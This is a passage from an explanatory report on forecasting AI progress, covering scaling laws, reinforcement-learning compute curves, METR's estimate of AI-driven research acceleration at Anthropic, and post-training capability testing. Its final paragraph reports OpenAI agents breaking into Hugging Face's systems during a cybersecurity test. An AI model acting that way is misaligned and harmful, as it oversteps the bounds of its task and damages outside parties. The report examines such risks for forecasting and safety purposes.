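These cases do not establish an error rate, because most concern the same few trends over two years. One unexpected change, such as a new training method, can therefore make many forecasts wrong at once.

### Predictable loss and surprising abilities

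*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) points out that loss falls predictably as developers increase compute, data and model size, which encourages them to invest, but that nobody can predict well which specific abilities a model will gain. Researchers have since forecast some individual test scores from other scores or from smaller models, mostly for tests on which existing models already do slightly better than guessing. Nobody can yet predict well whether a new model will gain an ability that no existing model has shown.

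In *AI Scaling Myths* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that scaling laws describe how well a model predicts the next token, while users care about its abilities. They concluded that a trend in abilities could stop at any time, because no law governs how abilities grow with scale.

Their logical point stands, and earlier sections support it with evidence that models with the same loss can have quite different abilities if their training data differ. But anyone who took it as a reason to expect a slowdown over the next two years would have been wrong, because the best horizons grew from minutes in 2024 to at least half a day in 2026. Part of this growth came from new training methods rather than from scaling up pretraining, so it does not show that scaling alone would have been enough. A trend can still be useful for forecasting if nobody treats it as a law. Kapoor told MIT Technology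 Review in November 2026 that he was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks, and he welcomed the move towards such tests.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has changed more since 2024 than any other training method. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and each update makes the successful attempts more probable. The scaling laws for pretraining cannot predict the gains from reinforcement learning or other post-training.

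Khatri and colleagues looked for a separate law in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which drew on more than 400,000 hours of computation on graphics processors (GPUs). A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so instead of a power law they fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the success rate after compute C, R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Khatri and colleagues extrapolated the curve from the early part of a run and correctly predicted its later results, up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

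They also found that training recipes differ in their ceilings as well as in how efficiently they use compute, which matters for forecasts. In an invented example, two recipes both start at 20% with B equal to 1. The first has a ceiling of 60% and a C_mid of 1,000 GPU-hours, and the second has a ceiling of 70% and a C_mid of 4,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | First recipe | Second recipe |
|---|---|---|
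| 1,000 | 40% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 56% |
| 100,000 | 60% | 68% |

A developer who compared them after 1,000 hours would choose the wrong one. To estimate the ceiling, the developer has to train long enough to see the curve bend, much as fitting a scaling law for pretraining requires models large enough to reveal the irreducible loss.

The curve describes success only on new problems of the same kind as the training problems, so it does not show how much practising mathematics will improve a model's ability to plan an experiment. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers easily. It found no such change on WeirdML V2, which tests models without external tools, though Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Epoch warns that the acceleration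 may not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

The fast growth may also be temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a developer's compute, the developer can increase it fiftyfold by shifting compute from other work, until it uses half. After that, it can grow hardly faster than the total budget. The argument is sound if more compute is the main source of improvement, but by late 2026 another source had become important.

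### Models that help to build models

From August to October 2026, METR researchers examined internal data at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. If faster progress produces better models that speed up progress further, any trend fitted to past data will underestimate future progress.

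METR itself listed reasons for caution. The index measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It saw no bottleneck that would hold back progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

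Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. METR's judgment deserves some weight, because its researchers saw the data and, according to thezvi, had not expected to find much acceleration. Still, a forecast that assumes this feedback will continue is based on about one year of data from one company.

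### Testing in place of prediction

Developers' safety rules depend on what a model can do. Since nobody can calculate this from the training plan, developers determine whether a model has dangerous capabilities mainly by testing it after training. OpenAI's safety framework sets capability levels in areas such as cybersecurity, with Critical as the highest. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, a model it had built but not yet released, would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. In September, it designated Astra its first model at that level.

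The phrase "cannot rule out" reflects how such tests work. If a model fails tasks that are easier than a real attack, despite having good tools and enough attempts, testers can reasonably conclude that it could not carry out the attack. If it passes, they know only that it is at least that capable. They then need harder tests or must treat the model as dangerous without proof. OpenAI had to make such a precautionary judgment before it had a definite answer.

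Testing also takes time. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and does not cover every release. In August 2026, its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. If a company discovers a dangerous ability only after training, it already has a model that it must protect from theft and from misuse by its own staff. Even imprecise trends can help by indicating when to prepare harder tests and stronger security.

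The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by independent experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, considers slower, steady and much faster progress all plausible up to 2030. It also warns that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. Forecasters must therefore still extrapolate from test results to behaviour in use, though this is usually a smaller step than predicting from the training plan.

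### What the trends can support

Forecasts of aggregate measures over the next year have the most support. The doubling time of METR's time horizons changed little when the analysis was varied in many ways, and the capabilities index averages out the quirks of individual tests. A forecast of the time horizon a year ahead should still give the whole range from 43 to 209 hours, unless the forecaster has a reason to prefer the trend from one past period.

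Forecasts of specific abilities have less support than forecasts of average performance, because a rise in the average does not determine which abilities contribute to it. If models already show some of an ability, trends in that ability help. OpenAI's separate success rates for different kinds of research work are a good start.

Forecasts of dates are weaker still, because they combine a trend with an assumption about what level of capability is enough. Suppose the level is completing tasks that take a person a month, or 167 hours. Reaching that from a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 takes 3.8 doublings, or 11 months at the fastest of METR's three rates and about two years at the slowest. If models' horizon on real tasks is shorter than on the benchmark by Naam's factor of 33, it takes five more doublings, for a total of nearly five years at the slowest rate. Forecasters who agree on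 every measurement could therefore give dates four years apart. Even this range may be too narrow, because Naam's factor is for an 80% success rate and he thinks the gap is widening.

These trends provide almost no support for forecasts of behaviour. A time horizon measures a model's ability to complete tasks, and researchers have no comparable curve for which actions it will attempt. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A good forecast of the agents' skill could have predicted that they would be able to do this, but not that they would do it during a test.
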